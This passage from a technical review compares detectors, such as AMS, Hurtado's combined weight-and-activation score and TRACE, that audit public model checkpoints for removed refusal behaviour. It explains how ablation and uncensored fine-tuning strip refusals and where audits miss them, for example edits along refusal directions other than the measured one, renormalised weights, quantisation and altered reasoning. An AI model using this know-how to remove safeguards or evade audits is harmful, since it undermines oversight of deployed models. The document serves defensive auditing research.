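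AMS classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 88%. Half the models belonged in the "pass" category, so a scanner that passed everything would have scored 50%.

The four errors differ in seriousness. In two of them, a modified model passed despite complying with at least 97% of harmful prompts. In another, an ablated model labelled "warning" was rated "critical" under the recalculated thresholds, which hardly counts as a failure.

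The remaining error was on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the official release that rarely refuses. Its separation was only 1.39σ, similar to that of some uncensored fine-tunes. Messenger regards this as a success for AMS because the score matched the model's behaviour better than the label did. But nobody had removed refusal behaviour from this model. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* states that the instruction-tuned model "does not have any moderation mechanisms". In an audit for removed refusals, this result would be a false alarm, and Tier 1 cannot avoid such alarms because it has no original model to compare with.

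Separation can also be wide in a model that has had no safety training. Messenger's full results include the base version of Gemma-2-9B, which was not among the 14. It passed with 5.29σ on harmful content, compared with 4.66σ for the instruction-tuned version, so pre-training alone seems to be enough to separate the two sets of prompts, at least in Gemma. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.69σ.

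The choice of token may be part of the explanation. Messenger's example code for one popular inference engine submits a prompt without chat formatting. If the scanner does the same, it measures activations at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that they reflect harmfulness more than refusal.

### How far 14 models can support the results

The individual scores are imprecise. Messenger calculated a 95% interval for every model and concept by resampling the 16 pairs 1,000 times and recalculating the separation each time. The median width of these intervals was 3.4σ, almost as large as the pass threshold of 3.5σ. Of the 42 intervals, 26 included the threshold, so a different choice of prompts could easily have changed those ratings.

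Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37σ, above its interval of 3.64σ to 7.95σ. Messenger attributes this to a systematic upward bias, since AMS uses the same prompts to find the direction and to measure separation along it. The bias may not always be upward, because both base Llama models scored slightly below their intervals. Messenger recommends reporting the interval's lower bound instead of the single score. If AMS applied its pass threshold to the lower bound, four of the six ordinary releases that pass on harmful content would no longer pass.

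Messenger also compared separation on harmful content with how often each model complied with 20 harmful prompts. The correlation was −0.546, so models with wider separation tended to comply less. With 14 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.83. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was −0.42 and not statistically significant. The correlation between compliance and the lowest of the three separations, which is the score Tier 1 uses, was also not significant.

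Most of this relationship between separation and compliance comes from differences between groups of models. Among the six ordinary releases that passed on harmful content, the correlation is about 0.04. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a separation of 5.67σ and complied with 57% of the prompts, while the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had a separation of 4.66σ and complied with 5%. A very low separation may be a useful warning, but among models that pass, separation is a poor guide to which one refuses more.

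Even in a sample this small, one model with wide separation and almost no refusals is enough to show that separation can miss a removal, and one official release with low separation is enough to show that it can raise a false alarm. These cases don't show how often either error would occur on Hugging Face.

Hurtado ran a larger, more informative test on 57 uncensored checkpoints and 37 with harmless modifications, setting the thresholds on some model families and testing them on others. Tier 1 detected 35% of the uncensored checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. Tier 2 detected 42% and wrongly flagged 20%, with an AUROC of 0.66. Hurtado was comparing AMS with a rival method, and describes the Tier 2 score as the checkpoint's separation relative to the original model's. If the test left out AMS's comparison of directions, the results would understate Tier 2's performance.

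### Checks on ρ

Ablation tends to shrink activations as well as change their direction, and the last row of the table shows that shrinkage alone can lower ρ. To measure this effect, Hurtado rescaled every activation to the same length and recalculated ρ for ablated models from two families, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. The range of ρ rose only from 0.04–0.24 to 0.07–0.32, so shrinkage explains only a small part of the drop.

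ρ does not fall to zero, even though exact ablation should leave no component along the direction it removes. This is probably partly because Hurtado measures along a separate direction for each layer, while the basic method removes a single direction from the whole model. In most layers, the removed direction would overlap only partly with the measured one.

Hurtado also checked whether ρ responds to refusal in particular or to any concentrated edit. The edit at right angles to r, which had an E1 of 1.0 but left the model refusing, gave a ρ of about 0.99. Removing r itself brought ρ down to about 0. So ρ distinguished two edits that E1 could not, although this is only one pair.

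Hurtado presents the score of 0.99 as a weakness, since it means ρ can miss an edit along another direction. But the model still refused, so there was no removal to detect. A harder test would be an edit that ends refusals without changing r.

### Refusals along other directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging over prompts. A direction qualified if adding it made the model refuse more and removing it made the model answer harmful requests, with little effect on its responses to harmless ones.

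They found whole regions of directions that control refusal, and they call these regions cones. A two-dimensional cone consists of two directions at right angles and every mixture of them in positive amounts. The Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. Cones with more dimensions were less reliable, especially in smaller models, where more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect.

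Removing a direction at right angles to r leaves ρ unchanged within the same layer, but it can change ρ in later layers, because they compute their output from the altered activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction at right angles to r, the activations in later layers lined up less closely with r. An auditor could therefore see ρ fall even though nobody had removed r.

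The researchers then searched for refusal directions without this side effect and found several. Removing one barely changed how closely harmful prompts lined up with r, yet models then answered some requests they had previously refused. Here ρ would stay close to 1 despite the change in behaviour. Each further direction had less effect on its own, but in Gemma 2 2B the effects added up when the researchers removed several together.

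*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more helped little. However, different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. Someone could therefore remove most refusals with a single direction other than the one the auditor measures.

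Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety by instructing the models to refuse every request. Removing the safety directions did little to stop these refusals, and even five directions taken from the models' general refusals could not control them reliably. An auditor should therefore avoid such instructions when testing behaviour, since a model that has lost its safety refusals may still refuse when told to.

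The natural remedy is to measure the gap along several directions. Finding these directions used to take a lot of computing, but *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports a method that takes seconds and works on both Qwen 2.5 and the reasoning model Qwen 3. Winninger tested the directions by removing them, so their value for auditing is still unknown. It is also unclear how sets of directions found by different methods relate, so two auditors could give the same candidate different scores.

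Even so, r may capture a good deal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* breaks activations down into smaller features and finds a core common to many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to each kind. An edit that removed the common core would probably be visible along r, while one targeting a single kind of refusal might not be.

### Refusals that depend on written reasoning

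Separation and ρ both use activations from before the model has written anything. This suits ordinary chat models, which usually start a refusal in the first few words of the answer. But a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often many sentences long, that can determine whether it refuses.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* shows that how far a reasoning model complies depends on its chain of thought as well as the prompt. The researchers tested four open-weight models on 1,946 prompts, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain were much more alike in how far they complied than answers to the same prompt in general.

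For two of the models, the researchers then selected 32 prompts each for which the chain mattered most, and regenerated the rest of the reasoning from successive sentences to see when the outcome became fixed. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it was often fixed after the first sentence. For one prompt about identity theft, the model nearly always complied if it began its reasoning by trying to work out how someone might do it, and always refused if it began by noting that someone was asking. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually. These prompts were unusual, and many others led to a refusal whatever the models wrote in their reasoning.

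An uncensored fine-tune could therefore change how a model reasons about a request while leaving the activations at the end of the prompt mostly unchanged, so ρ would stay near 1. The ratio could also be unstable if the original had only a small gap at that point, because a small change in the candidate would change ρ a lot.

Activations still affect compliance in reasoning models. Removing a refusal direction raised compliance in all four models tested, although less reliably than in chat models. It also typically cut scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value. Benchmark scores might therefore help detect ablation in reasoning models, although they reveal little about it in chat models.

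In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of activations and written reasoning on refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. Shifting the activations away from refusal made the model comply with fewer than half of the requests when its original reasoning stayed in place, and with nearly all of them when it could rewrite the reasoning under the same shift. With the activations back to normal, the rewritten reasoning alone made it comply with about half. This suggests that the activations and the written reasoning each contribute to refusal, at least in this model.

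An auditor could extend ρ by also measuring activations during the reasoning. But the original and the candidate will usually write different reasoning, so their tokens will not correspond. Giving both models the same reasoning would solve that problem, though it would also hide any change in what the candidate writes on its own. Hurtado describes auditing reasoning models from their activations alone as an open problem.

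## Scoring a checkpoint on weights and activations together

E1 and ρ are misleading on different checkpoints. E1 can be high after a harmless edit concentrated in one direction, while ρ can stay close to 1 after someone removes refusals along a direction other than r. Hurtado therefore adds the two into one score, so that a reassuring value of one can offset an alarming value of the other.

### The steps of the audit

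The auditor needs the candidate, a trusted copy of the original, and a fixed set of paired harmful and harmless prompts. The auditor first computes a refusal direction for each middle layer of the original. Hurtado never computes these directions on a candidate, so changes to the candidate cannot affect the directions used to judge it.

The auditor then runs both models on the prompts to obtain ρ, and decomposes the weight differences to obtain E1. Adding the two numbers directly would make little sense, because removal lowers ρ but raises E1, and because one may vary much more than the other between checkpoints. Hurtado's solution is to reverse the sign of ρ and standardise both. Standardising a number means subtracting the average for a reference population of checkpoints and dividing by that population's standard deviation:

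$$z(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The audit score is the sum of the two standardised numbers:

$$s = z(-\rho) + z(E_1)$$

The score is the sum of two parts, one from the weights and one from the activations, and both count equally. A higher score is a stronger sign of removal. Hurtado also tried a logistic regression, which learns the weighting from the data, but it did no better than the sum.

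The auditor sets the threshold using checkpoints whose status is already known. For each possible threshold, the auditor calculates Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and keeps the threshold with the highest J. In the nine-checkpoint example from the first section, a threshold of 0.5 gives a J of 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all four modified checkpoints but wrongly flags two of the five intact ones, for a J of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The auditor would therefore choose the lower threshold, even though it doubles the false alarms from one to two.

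The audit outputs either a flag or no flag, together with the values of ρ and E1. Hurtado intends a flag to prompt a manual review, not an automatic rejection.

### Two invented checkpoints

Suppose that ρ and E1 both average 0.6 in the reference population, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for ρ and 0.3 for E1. The threshold is 0. These numbers and both checkpoints are invented.

| Invented checkpoint | ρ | E1 | z(−ρ) | z(E1) | Sum | Result |
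|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated copy | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Flagged |
| Benign merge | 1.0 | 0.75 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Not flagged |

The merge has a higher E1 than the average checkpoint, and an auditor who flagged every checkpoint with an E1 of at least 0.5 would flag both the merge and the ablated copy. But the merge has the same gap between harmful and harmless prompts as the original, which brings the sum below the threshold.

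The reviewer needs the component scores because different checkpoints can have the same sum. In this invented population, a ρ of 0.2 with an E1 of 0.6 gives a sum of 1, as does a ρ of 0.6 with an E1 of 0.9. In the first case, most of the evidence is in the activations, and the reviewer might test the model's behaviour next. In the second, most of it is in the weights, and the reviewer would want to know which direction the edit acts along.

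### The checkpoints behind the error rates

Hurtado compiled a registry of 273 public checkpoints from four families: Qwen, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma. Processing each one required downloading its full weights, generating answers for a guard model to judge, and computing both scores. Hurtado completed this for 71 checkpoints, using a single 64-gigabyte workstation.

Of the 71 checkpoints, 57 answered harmful prompts in ways that the guard model, Qwen3Guard, classified as unsafe. Hurtado used these as the positives, the checkpoints a detector should flag, and left out the other 14, which still refused. Hurtado calls all the positives abliterations in the abstract, but also counts uncensored fine-tunes among them in the appendix.

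That exclusion probably makes the test easier. If some of the 14 were failed attempts at ablation, their weights could contain the same trace as the weights of successfully ablated models, and the audit would have had to distinguish failed attempts from successful ones.

The 37 negatives were benign edits of models from the same families: 26 instruction fine-tunes, nine merges and two other instruction-tuned models. Hurtado counts them separately from the 71 checkpoints with guard labels and classifies them by type of edit. Some may have lost refusals by accident, so flagging one of those would not be entirely wrong.

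To check the labels, Hurtado had a second guard model, Granite Guardian, judge saved answers from 59 checkpoints. The two guards agreed on 55 of them, or 93%. If most checkpoints belong to one category, two guards that labelled at random in the same proportions would also agree often. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this, was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 70% of checkpoints.

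The guards also measured slightly different things. Granite Guardian scores whether an answer is harmful, not whether it is a refusal, and three of the four disagreements involved checkpoints that complied but whose answers it did not score as harmful. Hurtado's positives are therefore models that have stopped refusing. That is the right category for this audit, but the label does not show that their answers would help anyone do harm.

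### How well the combined score works

With the threshold set on all 94 checkpoints, the combined score caught 53 of the 57 uncensored ones and wrongly flagged five of the 37 benign ones. Hurtado also applied a cut-off to each measure alone. Flagging an E1 of 0.5 or more caught about 51 uncensored checkpoints and wrongly flagged eight benign ones. Flagging a ρ below 0.5 caught only 36 and wrongly flagged five.

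These rates are somewhat optimistic because Hurtado set the threshold and tested it on the same checkpoints. Hurtado therefore also left out one model family at a time, set the threshold on the others, and tested it on the omitted family. The table gives these held-out results alongside the AUROC on the full set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign checkpoints correctly passed, so guessing would score 0.5.

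| Detector | AUROC | Held-out detection | Held-out false positives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| E1 alone | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| ρ alone | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| AMS Tier 2 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| AMS Tier 1 | not given | 0.35 | 0.06 | about 0.65 |

The last balanced accuracy is calculated from the two rates beside it.

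Combining the measures helps most when the model family is new. On held-out families, the rates imply about four false alarms for both E1 and the combined score, but the combined score detected 51 uncensored checkpoints and E1 detected 41. On the full set, the advantage over E1 was much smaller. AUROC rose by 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.09), so the true gain could be close to zero.

Hurtado mentions four missed checkpoints next to the held-out results in the abstract, but that count is for the full-set threshold. The held-out detection rate of 0.90 means about six misses.

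The held-out test is also less demanding than it may sound, because it covered only four model families and two of them, Qwen and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek, are closely related. If Hurtado held these two out separately, the threshold for one was set partly using examples of the other. Results could be worse on an entirely new architecture.

### The comparison with AMS

Both tiers of AMS did much worse than the combined score on this set. Hurtado attributes ρ's advantage to its use of the original model as a reference. He notes that held-out detection is lowest for Tier 1, which has no reference, higher for Tier 2, which has one, and highest for ρ.

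But false positives rise in the same order, and balanced accuracy is slightly lower for Tier 2 than for Tier 1, so having a reference cannot be the whole explanation. It probably matters more that ρ uses the original model's refusal direction, while AMS recomputes the direction on the candidate.

If the test left out Tier 2's comparison of directions, adding it should help in some cases. Messenger found that the harmful-content direction in an ablated Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the original's, below the required 0.8.

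It might not help in other cases. Messenger reports that Tier 2 caught an ablated Gemma 2 9B that Tier 1 had passed. At the layer where the original Gemma's separation was widest, the cosine similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within Messenger's limits for a pass. Messenger counts the model as caught because the similarity was lower at other layers, falling to 0.70, so a version of AMS that checked a single layer would have passed it.

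### Why the two measures complement each other

Removal lowers ρ and raises E1, so the correlation of −0.41 between them mostly shows that they agree. Hurtado presents it as a sign that they complement each other, but a correlation of −1 would make one of them redundant. The better evidence that they complement each other is that each corrects particular mistakes made by the other.

E1 compensates for ρ's weakness when someone removes refusals along several directions at once, and in reasoning models where refusal is determined during the written reasoning. According to Hurtado, the weight difference stays concentrated in both cases, so E1 remains high and the combined score flags the checkpoint.

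ρ makes up for E1 on concentrated edits that have nothing to do with refusal, such as the invented merge. It can do this only if it is high enough to outweigh E1, and one of Hurtado's own experiments shows that it sometimes isn't. Hurtado reports that the combined score still flagged the model edited at right angles to r, and treats this as a success because the edit had escaped ρ. But the model went on refusing, so for an audit of removed refusals it is a false alarm. It suggests that a sufficiently concentrated edit will trigger a flag even when the gap along r is fully intact.

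### Missed checkpoints and false alarms

Hurtado does not name the four uncensored checkpoints that the combined score missed, but describes them as ordinary ablation variants. None came from the multi-direction method or a reasoning model. On a plot of ρ against E1, they fall among the benign edits, so moving the threshold far enough to catch them would also flag more benign models.

The misses are surprising because they were ordinary ablations, which should be the easiest to detect. Their makers may have restored the lengths of the matrix rows after ablation, which lowers E1. That alone wouldn't explain a high ρ, so the ablation may also have used a direction that overlapped only partly with the ones Hurtado measured. Nobody else can check these explanations without the names of the checkpoints.

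The five false alarms were two of the nine merges (22%) and three of the 26 instruction fine-tunes (12%). Hurtado concludes that false alarms concentrate in merges, which tend to be the more aggressive low-rank edits. The numbers are too small to establish this, since five false alarms distributed at random among these 35 checkpoints would include at least two merges 38% of the time.

Merges are still likely to cause trouble. A merge that includes a LoRA fine-tune inherits its low-rank update, and a merge can also inherit an ablation. If someone averages an original model with an ablated copy in equal parts, every entry of the weight difference is halved, but E1 is still 1. Such a model may keep many of its refusals, and whether flagging it counts as an error depends on how many.

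### How far to trust the error rates

With 37 negatives, each false alarm changes the false-positive rate by 2.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out rate of 0.11 runs from 0.03 to 0.22, so an auditor might have to review between 30 and 220 of every 1,000 benign checkpoints. The interval for the detection rate is narrower, from 0.81 to 0.96. Both intervals are calculated as if the checkpoints were independent, so they may be too narrow if several came from the same maker or original model.

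None of the negatives had extra safety training, and Hurtado acknowledges that this makes the false-positive rate look better than it otherwise would. Hurtado relies on ρ to clear models with such training but gives no ρ for the hardened model that had an E1 of 1.0. The false alarm on the edit at right angles to r also suggests that a ρ near 1 might not be enough to clear a model.

None of the negatives was quantised either, although most uncensored uploads are. Messenger found that storing Llama 3.1 8B with 4 bits per weight changed the separation between harmful and harmless prompts by at most 4.4%, so quantisation seems to have little effect on measures based on activations. But it could lower E1 a lot. An ablated model might then have a ρ that suggests ablation and an E1 that doesn't, and the sum could fail to flag it.

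The score also depends on the reference population. Hurtado standardised against the same 94 checkpoints used in the test. Leaving each checkpoint out of its own standardisation did not change the AUROC, so no single checkpoint distorted the result. But this check barely changes the proportion of uncensored checkpoints in the reference population, which was 61%, compared with about half a percent of the models on Hugging Face.

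A different mix changes the averages, which moves every score by the same amount, and a new threshold can correct for that. It also changes the standard deviations, which alters how much each measure counts. If E1 had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the invented population instead of 0.3, the benign merge would score −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5 and the audit would flag it. Two auditors with different reference populations could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same file, unless they agree to use the same averages and standard deviations.

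Hurtado also tested an alternative that needs no reference population. It uses the surviving share from the opposite-alignment test and flags a candidate if too much of the original's component along r, or along any of several related refusal directions, has disappeared. Its held-out balanced accuracy was 0.82, about the same as E1 alone. Auditors who want scores they can compare across organisations might accept the lower accuracy.

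### Replications and competing detectors

The combined score comes from a single author, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of it. Hurtado lists a public registry among the paper's contributions, but according to the appendix, the code and the list of checkpoints are available only on request, and a public release is planned.

The closest thing to a replication tests only E1. *Cleave* measured rank-one energy on 44 public checkpoints, 23 of them ablated, and obtained an AUROC of 0.94, similar to Hurtado's 0.90. At a threshold with no false alarms, it detected 17 of the 23. A new method that also compares matrices with one another and with the original weights detected all 23 without a false alarm. The paper also includes a baseline credited to Hurtado, but that baseline looks for a collapse in a matrix's smallest singular value and uses neither E1 nor ρ, so its poor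 performance is not evidence about the combined score.

Other recent detectors look for harmful fine-tuning. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which uses only the weights. The auditor first fine-tunes several copies of the original model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, several more on refusals, and others on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. Within each group, the auditor averages the weight differences from the original to get a typical update for that kind of training, then averages the updates for refusals and ordinary tasks into one harmless update.

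TRACE approximates the candidate's weight difference as a mixture of the harmful and harmless updates, and scores the candidate by the harmful update's share of that mixture. If the best fit uses 0.6 of the harmful update and 0.2 of the harmless one, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The most informative test used pairs of models trained on identical prompts, where one model learned to comply with the harmful ones and the other learned to refuse them. TRACE separated them with an AUROC of 0.99. A method adapted from WeightWatch, which decomposes the weight difference much as E1 does, scored 0.57. This fits the earlier evidence that the shape of a weight difference indicates little about whether training added or removed refusals. The result does not test E1 directly, because Bao and colleagues decomposed different matrices, the ones their LoRA training had changed.

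TRACE has its own drawbacks. The auditor must train a set of reference models for every original, although four to eight of each kind were enough in the tests. Bao and colleagues trained the test checkpoints themselves, so the results may not hold for public uploads. TRACE also detects only the kinds of change it has references for. On models with planted backdoors, its AUROC was 0.23, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.72 once the researchers added backdoored models to the references. The standard references do not cover ablation either.

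An activation-based detector's results can depend heavily on who runs the test. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the activations of two models on unlabelled prompts, after filtering out differences that reflect only writing style. Parekh reports an AUROC of 1.000 even when just 1% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. When Bao and colleagues adapted CANARY as a baseline, it scored between 0.66 and 0.73. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models and training data differed, but no one else has yet put Hurtado's AUROC of 0.95 to a similar test.

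## Telling ablation from fine-tuning

A high audit score is evidence that a model has lost its refusals, but it doesn't show how. Nor does a trace of ablation prove that the refusals are gone, because someone can ablate a direction unrelated to refusal and leave a model that still refuses. Knowing the method helps an auditor judge whether the removal was deliberate, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals unintentionally, while an edit that exactly cancels the refusal direction is hard to make by accident.

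No published study appears to have measured how often an auditor can tell whether a model was ablated or fine-tuned. Hurtado counted ablated models and uncensored fine-tunes together as positives, so its error rates don't measure how well the two can be told apart. Messenger sorted modified models into four classes, but derived the classes from the same few models that illustrate them. A direct test would need checkpoints whose makers documented every step, and would count how often an auditor named the right method. For now, an auditor has to rely on knowing how each method works and on individual cases.

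### What each method should leave

The table lists what an auditor should expect when comparing a candidate model with the developer's instruction-tuned release. Most entries are predictions, and some of the cases below contradict them.

| | Ablation | Merged LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Training a base model on data without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices changed | Those that write to the residual stream, often in only some layers | Those the trainer selected | Nearly all | Nearly all |
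| Rank of each change | One for each direction removed | At most the rank of the LoRA, before rounding | Up to full rank | Up to full rank |
| Same output direction in every matrix | Yes, if the editor used one r throughout | Not closely | Not closely | Not closely |
| Original weights' component along r | Cancelled | Mostly intact | Mostly intact | Mostly intact, since both models share their pre-training |
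| ρ | Near 0 | Anywhere from low to near 1 | Anywhere from low to near 1 | Low, unless the base model already separates the prompts |
| Rotation of the refusal direction | Usually large | Varies | Varies | Large |

A LoRA changes each matrix it targets by the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA (*Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space*, 2025), and merging adds this product to the original weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the change has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so its E1 lies between 1/16 (about 0.06) and 1. If E1 is 1, the change has rank one, like an ablation. But each matrix gets its own B, so the output directions need not match across the model, and the training objective doesn't require the change to cancel the original weights' component along r.

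The last column is different because the candidate never was a copy of the instruction-tuned release. Both models descend from the same base model, so the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = (W_{\text{candidate}} - W_{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

The first bracket is the change from the new training, and the second is the change from the developer's own training. An auditor who compares the candidate only with the instruction-tuned release will see the two changes combined.

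### Messenger's four classes

Messenger classifies models by whether the activations for harmful and harmless prompts have moved closer together, and whether the direction between them has turned. Here is one model from each class. The cosine similarities for the two ablated models are averaged over layers 20% to 90% of the way through the model.

| Model | Official model's separation | Copy's separation | Cosine with the official direction | Compliance with harmful prompts |
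|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 2.9, trained on data without refusals | not given | 1.32σ | 0.38 | 95% |
| Ablated Llama 3.1 8B | 5.67σ | 3.33σ | 0.45 | 93% |
| Ablated Gemma 2 9B | 4.66σ | 4.54σ | 0.84 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B | 5.67σ | 5.45σ | not given | 97% |

The first class, training removal, covers models that never had the developer's safety training. Two Dolphin models and two base Llama models all had separations below 1.5σ. Messenger compared Dolphin 2.9 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the nearest official release, and found 53% less separation. If the 53% refers to harmful content, the official model's separation was about 2.8σ, which AMS would rate as a warning. The official Mistral release had a separation of only 1.39σ, so low separation is not specific to this class.

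The ablated Llama belongs to the second class and behaves much as the ablation formula predicts. At the layer where the original model's separation was widest, the separation fell from 5.67σ to 2.42σ. The table's 3.33σ comes from the layer where the ablated model's separation was widest. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions dropped to 0.30 in one middle layer, so most of the remaining difference between harmful and harmless prompts there lay along directions other than the original's.

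In the third class, the direction changes but the separation remains. The ablated Gemma answered every harmful prompt in the test, but its separation barely changed. According to Messenger, the model's maker said the standard edit worked poorly on Gemma 2 and used a modified procedure. Gemma 2 normalises the output of attention and of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, and this step multiplies every entry by its own learned factor. In the earlier worked example, the ablated matrix produced (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8). If the model then doubled the first entry, the output would be (3.2, −1.2), with a projection of 0.96 onto r. Two models labelled as ablated can therefore have different traces because their makers used different procedures.

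Messenger presents this Gemma as the case Tier 2 was designed to catch, although it stays within both of Tier 2's limits at the layer AMS would select. Messenger says the cosine similarity is below the 0.8 limit at most layers, yet the average is 0.84. A stricter rule that failed a model for falling below 0.8 at any layer would catch this Gemma, whose lowest value was 0.70. Messenger does not report how many harmless fine-tunes would also fail it.

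DarkIdol is the only example of the fourth class, in which neither the separation nor the direction changes much. Its separation stayed between 4.01σ and 5.45σ at every layer tested. Messenger describes the direction as intact but gives no cosine similarity for it. Nobody has published how DarkIdol's maker trained it, and Messenger suggests that training may have altered only the last layers or the final choice of words. An auditor could test the first possibility by checking which layers differ from the original model's.

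Another possible explanation is that AMS measures whether a model represents requests as harmful instead of whether it refuses them. Zhao and colleagues found that a model retrained to accept harmful requests still represents them as harmful. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) similarly found, across a range of training tasks, that fine-tuning left the overall arrangement of activations largely undisturbed but substantially changed the features identified by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express each activation as a combination of a few recurring features. Comparing features might therefore reveal a model like DarkIdol, although it would also pick up changes from harmless training.

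### Ordinary training also turns the direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) show in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning can also rotate the refusal direction, so rotation alone is not good evidence of ablation. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRAs on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They then repeated the training with 500 safety examples mixed into each task, made up of 350 refusals of harmful prompts and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones.

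Their measurements also allow an estimate of ρ. The candidate's gap along the original's refusal direction is the length of the candidate's difference vector times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At a single layer, therefore,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{length of candidate's difference vector}}{\text{length of original's difference vector}} \times \text{cosine similarity}$$

The estimates below use the published averages over three task orders. They come from one layer in each model, so they are not directly comparable with Hurtado's values, which are averages over many layers.

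| Model and training | Relative length | Cosine similarity | Estimated ρ | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52.1% |
| Mistral, three tasks | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 69.6% |
| Mistral, tasks and safety examples | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.0% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.8% |
| Llama, three tasks | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 38.3% |
| Llama, tasks and safety examples | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.2% |

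Both Mistral copies had rotated further than the ablated Gemma did on average, and both would fail AMS's limit of 0.8. Yet one answered more harmful requests than the original, while the other answered almost none. The two Llama copies had nearly the same ρ despite a difference of 37 percentage points in compliance. A moderate rotation or a moderate fall in ρ therefore doesn't show that a model has lost its refusals, let alone that ablation was the cause.

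Very low values are more informative. None of these copies came close to the cosine similarity of 0.30 in the ablated Llama, or to the ρ of about 0 that Hurtado measured after removing r. But this comparison covers only a handful of models, and heavier training could rotate the direction further.

### Full fine-tunes with concentrated changes

Rank may not reliably distinguish ablation from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so its effects should spread over many directions and give a low E1. But Hurtado reports that E1 stayed high in six fully fine-tuned Qwen models as they became uncensored. Some were trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation).

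Hurtado reports this result in one sentence, without scores or a description of the training data, to show that natural fine-tuning does not evade the audit. If it holds, a high E1 would not distinguish ablation from full fine-tuning.

The arithmetic of training suggests how this could happen. When a matrix processes a token with input a, that token contributes a multiple of δaᵀ to the update, where δ is the direction in which the output needs to move. Each contribution has rank one, and the full update is roughly their sum. Suppose two tokens have the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both outputs need to move along (1, 0), the sum is

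$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has an E1 of 1. If the second output needs to move along (0, 1) instead, the sum is the identity matrix, with an E1 of 0.5.

Training a model to stop refusing requires a similar change on every harmful prompt, so it may resemble the first case even though training can change every weight. Training on a wide variety of tasks should be closer to the second. Hurtado's benign checkpoints fit this explanation, because only about eight of the 37 had an E1 of 0.5 or more. Jain and colleagues' finding that safety training acts through a few directions also fits. Neither result tests the explanation directly. A direct test would fine-tune the same model on narrow and broad data and compare the resulting spectra.

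The shared-direction test may also be weaker here than it first appears. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so training could push the outputs of neighbouring layers in similar directions. The opposite-alignment test seems more promising, because there is no particular reason for training to cancel the original component along r. Hurtado does not report that measure for the six models.

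### Published variants of Gemma 4

The most detailed measurements of the models people upload come from Abliterlitics, a forensic project that publishes its results on Hugging Face under the account DreamFast. The measurements are one practitioner's work, and nobody else appears to have checked them.

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* compares 23 modified copies of a small Gemma model with the original. It counts changed tensors, the arrays that store a checkpoint's weights, most of which are single matrices. Each copy differs from the original in 21 to 381 of its 719 tensors.

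| Tensors changed | Copies | Changed tensors per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output only | 3 | 21–29 |
| Attention-output and MLP-down | 10 | 34–84 |
| Those two types plus query and key matrices in attention | 1 | 89 |
| MLP matrices and a related gate, no attention | 1 | 152 |
| Seven types in every layer | 4 | 294 |
| Twelve types | 4 | 345–381 |

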